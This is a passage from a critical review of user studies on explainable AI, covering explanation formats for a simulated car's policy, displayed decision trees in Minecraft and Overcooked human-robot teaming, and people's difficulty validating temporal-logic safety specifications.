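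Participants rated the simplified text more useful than the tree, although on average people made worse predictions with it. Tambwekar and Gombolay call this a trade-off between preference and performance, and conclude that people find text-based explanations significantly more usable than trees and programs. That conclusion is broader than their results. They do not report the same usefulness advantage over the tree for the basic text. Participants rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the pseudo-code (p < 0.001), with no reported difference among the three. On intention to use, the only reported difference is between the simplified text and the pseudo-code (p < 0.05). Their discussion also gives p < 0.001 for the preference for language, which matches the comparison with pseudo-code, but the figure for the comparison with the tree was p < 0.05.

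"Preference" is also a slightly misleading word, because each participant saw only one format. The people who saw the simplified text rated it higher than other people rated the tree. Someone who used both and noticed that they made fewer mistakes with the tree might well prefer the tree.

The ratings still matter. One participant, who preferred visual learning, relied on their first impressions from the video instead of the text explanation. Another wrote that the pseudo-code made them "second guess" their initial choice, and someone else called it "functionally useless".

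### Trust, and the effect of seeing a crash

No format significantly changed people's trust in the car. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that participants may not have felt immersed enough to think about the consequences of riding in it. They chose not to use a common trust scale for explainable AI because it assumes considerable experience with the system, and their participants were new to the car.

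The result would be unsurprising even with perfect measurement. All four formats describe the same car, so people who understand it equally well have no reason to trust it more because it was described in a diagram. Designers should want trust to depend on how well the car drives. Testing whether it does would require at least two policies, one safer than the other.

A smaller problem is that Tambwekar and Gombolay report analyzing trust with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired scores, although each person rated only one format. The appropriate test is the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, and they may have used it but written the wrong name.

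People who had watched the car reach the finish line had a better attitude towards it than people who had watched it crash (estimate 12.0, standard error 4.6, p < 0.05, again on a transformed scale). The ending had no significant effect on ratings of usefulness, ease of use or intention to use, or on the prediction score. A standard analysis suggested that the ending had a large effect on trust, but the data didn't meet the assumptions of that analysis, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no firm conclusion.

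Seeing a crash did not measurably impair people's ability to use the policy, which is mildly reassuring. But the policy was the same in both videos, so people who saw the successful drive liked a car that was just as capable of crashing. The study didn't test whether participants could find the rule that caused the crash.

### Do novices predict better from text?

Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience of computer science, on a four-point scale from "very inexperienced" to "very experienced". If they were spread evenly across the formats, each format had 11 or 12 of them.

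Tambwekar and Gombolay report that people with low experience had significantly better "relative prediction scores" with the simplified text than with the tree (estimate −2.16, standard error 0.61, p < 0.001) or the pseudo-code (−1.44, standard error 0.61, p < 0.05). Readers could easily take this to mean that novices in computing predict the car's behavior better from plain text than from a tree, especially because the preprint's main text has "better prediction scores" without the word "relative".

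That reading is probably wrong. The estimate could be an interaction rather than a simple difference between novices who had the text and novices who had the tree. An interaction measures how much the tree's lead over the text changes between experienced people and novices, so it can be large even if novices also do a little better with the tree.

An appendix to the preprint describes these results as interaction effects, measured in correct answers. Low experience is associated with a gain of 1.012 correct answers for the simplified text relative to the tree, and 1.043 for the basic text. If the first figure were a simple difference, novices, who were 80% of the participants, would have got about one more question right with the simplified text than with the tree. For the tree to lead by 1.257 questions across all participants, the experienced 20% would then have needed to get more than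 ten extra questions right with the tree, which is impossible because there were only four questions.

The numbers make sense as interaction terms. A regression of this kind usually gives the tree's lead in a reference group and then an adjustment for the other group. If the experienced participants are the reference group, the tree's lead over the simplified text is 1.257 questions for them and 1.257 − 1.012 = 0.245 for novices. Between the same two groups, its lead over the basic text falls from 1.138 to about 0.1, and its lead over the simplified text on the confidence-weighted score falls from 2.517 to 0.357. Novices would then predict the car about equally well from the tree and from either text.

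This would also change the study's main result, because the large differences in the table above would apply only to the 46 participants with some experience, not to all 231.

Neither paper names the reference group, but the standard errors suggest that it is the experienced participants. With about 58 people per format, a standard error of 0.374 would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 2. That is the maximum for a score from 0 to 4, and it occurs only if half the people get everything right and the other half get everything wrong. With 11 or 12 people per format, the standard deviation would only need to be 0.9, which is much more realistic. The preprint's eight regression terms are also consistent with this reading, which would require three for the formats, one for the number of correct answers before the explanation, one for experience and three for the interactions.

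Other details fit less well. Tambwekar and Gombolay list the significant influences on each measure, and computer science experience isn't listed for any of them, although education is listed for usefulness and ease of use. The list may leave out interactions, and its column of tests for normality (whether the errors follow a bell curve) seems to be reversed, since the preprint reports a pass for a model that fails according to the list. The standard errors for some other measures, including usefulness, also don't fit a comparison of two groups, so the researchers may have coded experience in more than one way. The average score for each format, split by experience, would settle the question, but the data are confidential and other researchers have to request access.

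So the estimate is almost certainly an interaction, and the published results give no good evidence that novices predict better from text than from a tree. It is still unknown whether novices gain anything from the tree.

The gap between the formats people prefer and those that help them predict may come partly from combining experienced people and novices. More experience significantly reduced how much more useful both texts were than the pseudo-code. If experienced people predict better with the tree, and the high ratings for text come mainly from novices who predict equally well with either, then few individuals may prefer a format that makes their predictions worse. Tambwekar and Gombolay don't report how experience affects the usefulness of the tree relative to the text, which would test this.

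### What the driving task leaves out

Participants could see the policy whenever they made a prediction in the second round, so they could look up the answer instead of remembering how the car behaves. A correct prediction therefore shows that they could apply the policy to a scene, which is more than tracing requires, but not that they had learned it. A driver who has to take over in two seconds doesn't have time to read seven tests. Tambwekar and Gombolay also didn't analyze how long each prediction took, so a format could have led to better predictions by making people read slowly and carefully.

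The session took about 18 minutes on average, including the questionnaires, which is very little time for someone who has never seen a tree diagram or a line of code. The formats might rank differently after a week of use. Tambwekar and Gombolay propose an experiment over several days, with tasks that get harder as people adapt.

All four formats come from a single tree with eight leaves. A policy with a hundred leaves would need a huge diagram and pages of text, and these results don't show which would be worse. Four questions are also too few to cover eight leaves thoroughly.

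The car was a shape on a simulated road, and wrong answers had no consequences for participants. Tambwekar and Gombolay expect the results to carry over to other tasks that require a machine to make a series of decisions, but they want the study repeated in a realistic driving simulator or with a robot in a home. They would also replace the self-rating of computer science experience with a short test, which would be a clear improvement because people with very different levels of training could all report "some experience".

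### Fitting the format to the reader

Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that designers should fit the format of an explanation to the user. They argue that people may be unable or unwilling to use an explanation that doesn't suit them. People with little programming experience often found the pseudo-code confusing and discouraging. They propose an interface that recommends a format based on a person's background and lets the person adjust it.

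They don't want the interface to follow people's preferences alone, and cite *Towards balancing preference and performance through adaptive personalized explainability* (Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2024). In that study, people followed bad advice less often when the system balanced preference with performance than when it considered only preference.

The driving study supports this proposal only indirectly, because Tambwekar and Gombolay assigned the formats at random and nobody received one chosen to suit them. They also asked people whether they learn better from pictures or from words, an obvious basis for choosing between a diagram and a text, but the answer had no significant effect on predictions or ratings. Computer science experience is the main remaining candidate for deciding who should get which format, and the evidence for it comes from only 46 people.

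If the interaction means what it seems to mean, though, the case for choosing a format by the user's experience is stronger than the overall results suggest. Experienced users would get the tree, which would help them predict the car much more accurately. Novices could get the simplified text, which people rate as more useful, though their average score would be lower by perhaps a quarter of a question out of four. Going by the overall results alone, a designer would have to choose between the format that makes predictions more accurate and the one people rate as more useful.

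The alternative is to teach people to read the better format. In an earlier preprint, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) ask whether users would rather learn a useful format or have one fitted to them, and guess that most would want it fitted. But many people who supervise a robot will do so for months, and could spare an hour to learn to read a tree. One participant who struggled with the tree asked for animated instructions on the video to show how the rules worked. An experiment could teach novices to read the tree and compare their predictions with those of untrained novices who have the simplified text.

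## Working beside a robot whose decision tree is on the screen

The people who predicted the simulated car had no other task and could study its policy for as long as they liked, but someone who shares a job with a robot has to keep working. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested whether a decision tree on the screen helps during this kind of work. They used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. In one experiment people watched the game and answered questions about it, and in the other they played.

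### The house and the robot's two trees

The person and the robot, a character in the game, have to build a four-level house from about 90 planks, stone blocks and fittings such as doors and stairs. Only the person can do the building, but both can collect wood and stone, and the robot can also make planks, sticks, axes and pickaxes. The robot leaves its surplus in a shared chest. The person can't give it orders but can influence it, because its choices depend partly on what the person is doing.

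The robot works in a loop:

1. It observes the person and uses one tree to infer their current activity, such as building, chopping or crafting.
2. A second tree combines that inference with other values in the state and selects an action, such as chopping birch wood.
3. The robot carries out the action.
4. It puts its surplus in the chest and starts again.

Each tree has depth two and four leaves, like the fetching robot's. The inference tree stays the same, but the robot uses a different action tree in each of the job's five phases. Paleja and colleagues wrote all the trees by hand and adjusted the thresholds after a pilot with 30 people, to make the robot highly cooperative.

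The robot runs the trees on the screen, so they are not an approximation of some other policy. But a separate rule switches between the five action trees, based on the available resources and how much of the house is built, and the published description of the display doesn't mention this rule. Someone who understood the current tree perfectly could still mispredict what the robot will do just after a switch.

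The top of the screen shows the person's own view of the game next to the robot's view. The space underneath depends on the condition:

- With no explanation, it is empty.
- With the status phrase, it shows the text of the leaf that the robot has reached, such as "Chop Birch Wood".
- With the full tree, it shows the whole diagram and highlights the path that the robot has taken.

The full tree therefore contains all the information in the status phrase. A person who found the diagram too much to follow could have looked only at the highlighted leaf.

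### What people understood when they only watched

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening (level 1, perception), what it means (level 2, comprehension) and what will happen next (level 3, projection). Researchers often measure it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which the experimenter interrupts a simulation, blanks the screen and asks factual questions. People have to answer from memory, so this test is harder than the one in the driving study, where the policy stayed in view.

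Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each of the three displays, in random order. Every two minutes the game stopped for a quiz with three multiple-choice questions per level. Paleja and colleagues list all the questions in their supplement.

| Level | Example of a question (shortened) | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How much wood is in the chest? | None |
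| Comprehension | Does the robot consider whether it has a pickaxe? | Phrase better than no explanation (p < 0.05); tree better than no explanation (p < 0.001); tree better than phrase (p < 0.05) |
| Projection | What will the robot do next if the human repeats the current action? | Tree better than no explanation (p < 0.05) |

The overall tests were also significant for comprehension (χ²(2) = 34.2, p < 0.001) and projection (F(2,94) = 4.01, p < 0.05). Paleja and colleagues give the average scores only in a chart, but the test statistics indicate roughly how large the effects were. The comprehension result comes from Friedman's test, which Silva and colleagues used for tracing times. The statistic would reach its maximum of 96 if everyone's scores ranked the displays in the same order, so 34.2 means that the ranking varied considerably from person to person. For projection, the display accounts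 for about 8% of the variation in each person's scores across displays, a modest effect.

The perception result makes sense, because every condition showed both views of the game and the explanations contained nothing about how much wood was in the chest. It also suggests that the explanations didn't distract people much from the game, at least when they only had to watch.

The comprehension questions gave the tree a large built-in advantage. They were all true-or-false questions about which actions the current policy allows and which values it uses, and the tree shows both. The status phrase shows one action at a time and never shows the values. The questions therefore largely tested memory of a diagram that had been on the screen a moment earlier.

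The projection questions have a similar problem. Only one of the six in the supplement asks what the robot will do next. Four ask which conditions would lead it to a particular action, and one asks how the human could get it to chop wood. This is useful for a teammate to know, but the answers are in the tree and not in the phrase. The published results don't separate the six questions, so people may have become better at recalling the robot's rules without getting better at predicting its next move.

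### What happened when people had to build

Quizzes interrupt the work and can add stress, so Paleja and colleagues left them out of the building experiment. This was sensible, but it means nobody checked whether the players understood the robot as well as the watchers did. Paleja and colleagues label each display with the levels of situation awareness it supported in the watching experiment, and assume the same levels apply to the players.

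Thirty people aged 18 to 23 first built the house alone, while the robot stood idle, and then built it three more times with the robot, once with each display. Paleja and colleagues told them that they would play with three different robots, although the policy was always the same. Half the participants got information about both the robot's action and its inference about them, and the other half only about the action. Before the round with the tree, participants read a tutorial and answered questions that tested whether they could read a decision tree.

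The main measure was how long the team took to finish. Paleja and colleagues divided the participants into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts" based on two clusters in their solo building times.

| Group | Comparison | Faster condition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Status phrase and no explanation | Status phrase | p < 0.05 |
| Novices | Status phrase and full tree | Status phrase | p < 0.05 |
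| Experts | Either explanation and no explanation | No explanation | t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05 |
| Experts | Action only and action plus inference | Action only | F(1,15) = 5.27, p < 0.05 |

The displays also differed significantly overall for novices (F(2,22) = 4.67, p < 0.05). Novices did not do significantly better with the tree than with no explanation, and the amount of policy information made no significant difference to them. The paper charts the differences in building time but doesn't give them in minutes in the text, so it is hard to judge how much they would matter in practice.

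This study classed participants as novices or experts by how fast they built the house, not by their experience with AI or, as in the driving study, with programming. An AI researcher who built slowly would count as a novice, so the results don't show that people who know little about AI should get short phrases instead of trees. They also don't show how a true beginner at the game would do, because everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours and Paleja and colleagues dismissed anyone who needed more than ten minutes for a basic tutorial.

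### How firm the split is

Solo speed clearly mattered for the team's speed (F(1,26) = 23.5, p < 0.001), so the division reflects a real difference between people. It is much less certain that the explanations help one group and harm the other.

The published statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.02 for the novices' overall result and 0.04 for each of the two expert results. None is below 0.017, the threshold under a Bonferroni correction for three tests. Paleja and colleagues also chose the groups after looking at the data, and dividing the 30 people differently, or not at all, might have given different results.

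The paper reports separate tests for novices and experts but no test of whether the displays affected the two groups differently. A better analysis would use each person's actual solo time to test whether the effect of the explanation changes as solo time rises. It would also avoid labelling one person a novice and another an expert when they might have finished within seconds of each other.

The comparison between seeing one tree and seeing both is even weaker, because different people were in each condition. If the experts were split evenly, one group had eight people and the other had nine, so a couple of people working slowly that day could account for a good part of the difference.

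### Whether the tree takes too much attention

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lose more by attending to the explanation than they gain from a more accurate mental model of the robot. This is plausible, since a player who is reading the bottom of the screen isn't placing blocks. Experts slowed down further when they also got information about the robot's inference, as we would expect if reading takes time.

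The direct evidence is limited, however. Participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and their answers didn't differ significantly between displays. The tree may still have distracted them, since people may not notice losing a few seconds at a time. The researchers didn't track where people looked, so they can't tell how long anyone spent on the tree.

Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, tracked the eyes of thirteen participants as they searched a simulated building for victims, with and without text guidance from a language model. The guidance was advice about what to do rather than a displayed policy, but it competed with the task for attention, and people's gaze shifted towards the chat panel. They still rescued more victims per step with the guidance, although the total number they saved didn't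 change significantly.

Looking at the panel probably helped because of the information it contained. Requesting guidance also revealed the victims' health for five seconds, and participants had no other way to see it. In Minecraft, the robot's own view was always on the screen, so a player could usually see that the robot was chopping birch without reading a phrase about it. Diverting the same amount of attention could therefore be worthwhile in one task but not in the other.

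Oveisi and Manjunatha also found no significant difference between experts and novices in how much guidance improved their performance. With 13 participants, they could easily have missed a difference. They also classified people as experts based on tests of visual attention, which is quite different from building quickly in Minecraft.

### Whether the robot was already easy to predict

An explanation can't help much if people already know what the robot will do. Paleja and colleagues had tuned the robot to be cooperative, and they suggest that experts may have expected most of its behaviour. The division of labour also makes the robot easy to work with. The robot gathers and crafts while the person builds, so they rarely need to agree on who does what.

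The best evidence on this point comes from *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The 87 participants played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and get points for serving soup. Each participant's partner was a neural network with no readable policy. A second network, trained on records of the partner's games, predicted the partner's next three moves. Some participants saw these predictions as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor, while others saw random predictions or none.

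The predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens. The exception was Clear Division, where one cook can fill the pots while the other serves, and their paths hardly cross. Most teams settled on that arrangement without help. Random predictions didn't convincingly improve scores, so the benefit came from what the arrows showed rather than from having arrows on the screen.

The house-building task looks a lot like Clear Division, which could explain why the tree helped so little. The similarity doesn't explain why experts got slower, since the predictions neither helped nor hurt significantly in Clear Division. Something else must have slowed the experts, and the position of the display may be part of the reason. Players can see an arrow on the floor while looking at the game, but they have to look away to read a tree in a separate panel.

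Wang and colleagues' result also casts some doubt on whether a teammate needs to see the policy at all. In the four kitchens where the arrows helped, they showed people only the next few predicted moves and no rules, and between 60% and 87% of those predictions were correct. A tree is more general because it also shows what the robot would do in other states, but a person in the middle of a job may only need to know what it will do in the current one.

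### Other reasons for the slowdown

Some participants may not have read the tree. A novice who ignored it would finish in about the same time as with no explanation, which is roughly what happened. If so, the novices' result would not be evidence about whether reading the tree takes too much effort, and the short phrase may have worked better simply because people noticed it and read it at a glance.

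Curiosity might also have slowed the experts. Paleja and colleagues point out that players were free to do things just to see how the robot would react. A tree encourages this because it shows which of the player's activities changes the robot's choice, and with both trees on the screen there is more to try. Someone who stopped building to watch a different branch light up would finish later, even if they found the tree easy to read. Researchers could use a record of what players did in each round to distinguish experimenting from slow reading, but the published analysis covers only finishing times.

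In the Minecraft task, people could use the tree only to plan around the robot or steer it indirectly. Learning the tree had to help them enough to justify the time it took while they built a single house, before the display changed again. People who can edit a teammate's tree have a better reason to study it, and *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) studies such teams.

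### A similar experiment with a learned policy

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) reports the closest later experiment. It used Overcooked and tested only short status messages, with no tree, so it is not a replication. The agent's policy was trained, unlike the Minecraft robot's. A manager network chose one of twelve subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and worker networks carried it out.

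In a pilot with eight students, a message at every step was overwhelming. The final version sent at most one message every six seconds, and only at certain moments, such as when the person was blocking the way or the manager switched subtask. Fourteen people got no messages, 14 got text at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard a synthetic voice. Each person played four 80-second games.

Average scores were 125 without messages and 114 with them, but the difference was not significant (t(36) = −1.53, p = 0.136). Most participants were experienced gamers, and Fernandes and Sardinha describe the trend as consistent with the Minecraft finding that explanations can slow experts down. The trend is weak support for that finding because, by their calculation, a difference had to be at least 0.86 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the observed difference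 was 0.51.

They also suggest that explanations help people adapt faster, since scores rose by 9.3 points per game with messages and 4.6 without (p = 0.087). But the groups with messages may just have had more room to improve. The average scores and slopes imply that the group without messages started at about 118, the text group at 101 and the voice group at 99. By the last game, their scores were about 132, 125 and 133.

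The 17-point gap in the first game may have arisen because the group without messages happened to contain better players. This is more likely than the messages distracting people until they got used to them, since several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later games. A solo round beforehand, like the one in the Minecraft experiment, could have shown whether the groups differed in skill.

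### The ratings, and robots that change their minds

Participants in the building experiment liked the tree even though it didn't make them faster. Compared with no explanation, the tree improved their ratings of the robot's qualities as a teammate (p < 0.05), its intelligence (p < 0.05), how close they felt to it (p < 0.01), and their working alliance with it, roughly the sense of being on the same side (p < 0.05). The status phrase significantly improved only closeness (p < 0.05).

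Among people who got information only about the action, the tree also increased trust in the robot and the impression that it improved over time (both p < 0.05). The displays did not significantly affect how much people liked the robot, how smoothly they thought the team worked, or how much they thought the robot contributed.

Novices and experts gave similar ratings, so Paleja and colleagues analyzed the two groups' ratings together. Experts therefore still tended to think better of the robot with the tree, even though they finished later on average when they had explanations. Since the robot's policy never changed, some participants probably thought it was cleverer because it was well explained. A company that chose a display by asking its fastest workers which robot they preferred could slow those workers down.

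*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* describes a 2024 experiment in which people shared a real-time task with an agent driven by a language model. Giving the agent the ability to reason about its partner's state of mind helped people understand the agent and made them feel better understood, but did not significantly change the team's performance.

Explanations don't always make people like a robot more. In Fernandes and Sardinha's study, people who heard the spoken messages rated their bond with the agent at 3.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for text and 4.65 for no messages (F(2,35) = 6.98, p = 0.003). The manager network chose a subtask again at every step, so the agent could announce one and drop it a moment later. One participant in the text group noticed that, in the last two games, the agent repeatedly announced one task and then did another.

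The message was accurate when it appeared, since it came from the manager's choice, but people took it as a promise. The Minecraft robot's messages were easier to rely on because it finished each action before consulting the tree again, so a phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood" stayed true until the wood was chopped. This difference may partly explain why explanations improved the working alliance in one study and damaged it in the other. The voice itself could also have put people off, since Fernandes and Sardinha used whatever synthetic speech each participant's browser provided and didn't control its quality.

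### Building and supervising

The slowdown among experts is not a good reason to hide the policy from supervisors. Someone building a house loses time by looking at the tree, but a supervisor's job is to watch the robot. The people in the watching experiment were more like supervisors, and they learned more with the tree than with the phrase.

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments on systems that show people what the automation is doing and why. When people supervised an automated agent or responded to its proposals, this information tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the information into the main display. This fits the contrast between arrows on a kitchen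 floor and a decision tree in a separate panel.

The review supports showing a supervisor some information about the agent, but it barely covers how much of the policy to show. It counts many kinds of display as transparency, including displays of an agent's current resources, priorities and uncertainty about what will happen. Just over half the experiments had a military setting, mostly controlling drones or supporting ground troops.

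## Checking whether a robot's rules are safe

Supervisors may also have to approve a robot's rules before it starts work. Tracing involves following one path through the tree from one state, but a supervisor who approves the rules is judging them safe in every situation the robot could get into, and a single unsafe case makes that judgment wrong.

Checking is harder still when the rules are a logic specification. A decision tree picks one action in each state, whereas a specification allows any behaviour that meets its conditions. If a robot on a grid can stay put or move in any of four directions, it has 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) possible sequences of 20 steps. Most may break the rules, but the person approving the specification needs to be sure that all the rest are acceptable.

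### A rule that permits both a win and a loss

In signal temporal logic, G[a,b] ("always") means that a condition holds throughout the interval from time a to time b, and F[a,b] ("eventually") means that it holds at least once in that interval. The times count from the moment at which the formula applies, so a nested operator's times count from a moment within the outer operator's interval.

Take an invented game of capture the flag. A blue robot starts at home and has 20 steps to reach the flag and bring it back. It loses if it runs out of time or comes within one square of a red player, who never moves. An engineer writes this rule:

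G[0,20](distance to red > 1) and F[0,20](at the flag) and F[0,20](at home)

A robot that reaches the flag at step 6 and gets home at step 12, keeping clear of the red player, satisfies the rule and wins. A robot that walks to the flag and stays there also satisfies the rule, because it was at home at step 0, but it loses. The engineer can fix this by putting the return inside the trip to the flag:

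G[0,20](distance to red > 1) and F[0,10](at the flag and F[0,10](at home))

The inner ten steps start when the robot is at the flag, so being at home at the beginning no longer counts. The winning plan satisfies both versions, so someone who tests the rules with only that plan won't notice the difference.

One losing plan is enough to show that a specification is invalid, but showing that it is valid takes an argument that covers all the plans, however many winning examples someone has found.

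### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to make judgements of this kind. Most were volunteers from the general public, and others came from groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Participants learned the game and the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They were paid $5 plus $0.67 for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the highest score.

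Each case had a map and a specification, and three possible answers: the specification is valid, it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or it is invalid because blue could lose. The specification appeared in one of three formats:

- the raw formula
- English text with one condition per line and indentation for nested parts
- a decision tree with the conditions as its nodes

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would average 50%, better than the participants did, but would also approve every dangerous rule.

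The score is somewhat harsh as a measure of safety checking. A person who saw that a specification was invalid but gave the wrong reason apparently got no credit, even though they would have stopped the robot from running. The share of correct decisions to accept or reject must be at least 45% and is probably higher, but the paper doesn't report it.

The format had no significant effect on accuracy, though people tended to prefer the text, much as they did in the driving study. People still had trouble working out which plans the conditions allow when the symbols were translated into English, so unfamiliar notation isn't the main explanation for their errors.

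The tree format showed a specification that still allowed many different plans. A policy tree like the fetching robot's specifies the robot's action in every state, so it leaves less to imagine. The result is a warning against assuming that a tree is safe because it looks clear, but it isn't a direct test of whether people can validate a policy.

Complexity had no significant effect either, although the range was narrow. The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols, with operators nested two to four layers deep. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors with greater complexity and suggest that stronger influences may have masked an effect. They also note that even simple mobile robots usually need longer rules.

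Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace one long formula with a hierarchy of shorter ones. In their user study, people found complex tasks easier to understand in this form. This is promising for long specifications, but knowing what task a formula describes is easier than knowing that every plan that satisfies it is safe.

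### A tendency to approve

People judged valid specifications correctly more often than not (d = 0.82, p = 0.001), but they were usually wrong about invalid ones, which allowed blue to lose (d = −1.12, p < 0.0001). Here d is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, in standard deviations, and 0.8 is usually considered large.

The published text doesn't give separate percentages for valid and invalid specifications, but the two must average 45%. If people were right about 65% of the valid ones, for example, they were right about only 25% of the invalid ones.

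Random guessing among three answers produces twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so it could partly explain the negative figure for losing specifications. It can't explain the positive figure for valid ones, so people must have either recognized valid specifications or leaned towards answering "valid". Their poor results on losing specifications make the second explanation more likely.

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented game above, someone doing this would trace the robot to the flag and back, see that every condition holds, and approve the rule. This is a reasonable way to check that a rule can work, but a supervisor who relies on it will mostly miss the faults that matter. A rule that occasionally permits a collision could pass many test runs, whereas one that never permits success would probably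 fail the first run anyway.

### Experience and confidence

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.279 (p = 0.019), so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's rankings. Participants rated their own familiarity, but some counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic, so the researchers lowered ratings that didn't match the person's description of their experience.

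After this correction, 13 people had self-ratings of four or five out of five. Their confidence was very high and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right (d = 0.123, p = 0.002), but the difference was too small to be useful. With only 13 experts, the study could easily have missed a small difference among them. Even so, a team probably can't rely on its expert to say when a rule needs another look if the expert is highly confident in wrong answers.

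The experts rarely check specifications by hand in their work. They write formulas, prove things about them and build software that does the checking. Siu and colleagues suggest that people trained in auditing or quality assurance might do better because they practise looking for ways to break rules.

Researchers who work with these formulas every day may also overestimate how readable they are. This could help explain why none of the 25 papers that Siu and colleagues audited had tested interpretability on outside readers. Three cited social science to support their claims, but none used the cited findings in their algorithms. The audit is good evidence of a habit in the field, but it is not a complete count because it covered only papers from a single database search and stopped at 2022, before Luo and Liu's user study.

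### Misreading the logic

Some errors come from misunderstanding the operators themselves. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied these errors in linear temporal logic, which has the same "always" and "eventually" but counts steps and has no numerical intervals. They ran four rounds over two years, with 90, 57 and 11 students from successive runs of a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew the logic.

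They answered up to three kinds of question:

- Reading: translate a formula into English.
- Writing: translate an English sentence into a formula.
- Matching: decide whether a particular sequence of events satisfies a formula.

Greenman and colleagues distinguish a mistake, which could be a slip of the hand, from a misconception, which is a wrong idea about what the logic means. To tell the two apart, they had 11 students reason aloud in the final round. The researchers and students they tested made similar errors, and participants made more errors writing formulas than reading them.

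For example, suppose the fetching robot's safety rule is "if a person ever comes near the shelf, the robot must always be still". One translation is F(person near) → G(robot still), where the arrow means "if … then". This requires the robot to be still from the start of any run in which a person eventually comes near, even before they arrive. The engineer probably meant G(person near → G(robot still)), which requires the robot to be still from the moment a person comes near. Both formulas resemble the English sentence, and one of the questions in the study had the same form.

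The study began after two of the researchers went to a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to the logic contained an error, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This is an anecdote, but it shows why colleagues reviewing a faulty formula may not catch the mistake. If the writer misunderstands an operator and a reviewer shares the misunderstanding, the reviewer will think the formula is correct.

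Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the matching questions from this study to see whether people had the same trouble with negative cases. Accuracy was higher than in capture the flag. This is unsurprising because each question concerned a single sequence and had only two possible answers, and everyone had some training. People were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except one, which involved a set of sequences that did not satisfy the formula.

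That exception fits a bias towards approval but is weak evidence for it. It seems to come from the round with 11 students, so few that a real advantage for correct answers could easily fail to reach significance. Siu and colleagues also cite experiments by Vinter in which computer scientists showed a similar bias with Z, another specification language. In those experiments, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did.

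### Making people show an example

If people approve rules because they stop at the first winning plan, making them work through more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu, tested this with a simpler game in a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. A blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of any red player, and the red players never moved.

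Fifty-five people took part, and each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The formulas used the words "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols. They were longer than before, at 43 to 97 symbols, with a depth of three to five. There were three groups, apart from four people who thought aloud and whose results the researchers didn't include in the comparison:

- The control group read the specification and answered.
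- The practice group first had to draw paths for the robot. To answer "valid", they needed three paths that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they needed one that satisfied it and lost.
- The feedback group did the same, but software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | People analyzed | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
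| Control | 13 | 62% (13) | 20 minutes |
| Practice | 15 | 66% (16) | 36 minutes |
| Practice with feedback | 15 | 67% (16) | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant (p = 0.453). The paper gives the test statistic as 0.0804, which doesn't fit that p-value. A value of 0.804 would fit, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The table leaves out eight people who, by Hurley and colleagues' criteria, gave up on the task.

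The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the feedback and control groups runs from roughly 6 points worse with feedback to 16 points better. Reliably detecting a true gain of 5 points would take about 140 people per group. But practice roughly doubled the time people spent, so even a real gain of 5 points would take a lot of extra time.

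It's tempting to read the rise from 45% in the first study to 62% in the new control group as progress, but most of it comes from having two answers instead of three. Suppose people know the answer with probability k and otherwise guess among n options. Their expected accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/n

This gives k of about 0.18 for the first study and 0.24 for the new control group. The model is crude because people don't guess evenly, but it suggests that people in both studies knew the answer in at most about a quarter of cases.

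### What the paths reveal

The paths that people drew help explain why practice did so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some were off by one time step, while others missed whole parts of the specification. In the feedback group, the software rejected 108 of the 506 submitted paths. Many participants therefore had trouble matching even a single path to the specification, which is easier than working out what all the paths had in common.

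Answers accompanied by legal paths were more likely to be correct when the specification was valid (p < 0.0001), but less likely to be correct when it was invalid (p < 0.0001). People who wrongly approved a specification had often drawn legal winning paths. Some who rightly rejected one supported their answer with a losing path that the specification didn't allow.

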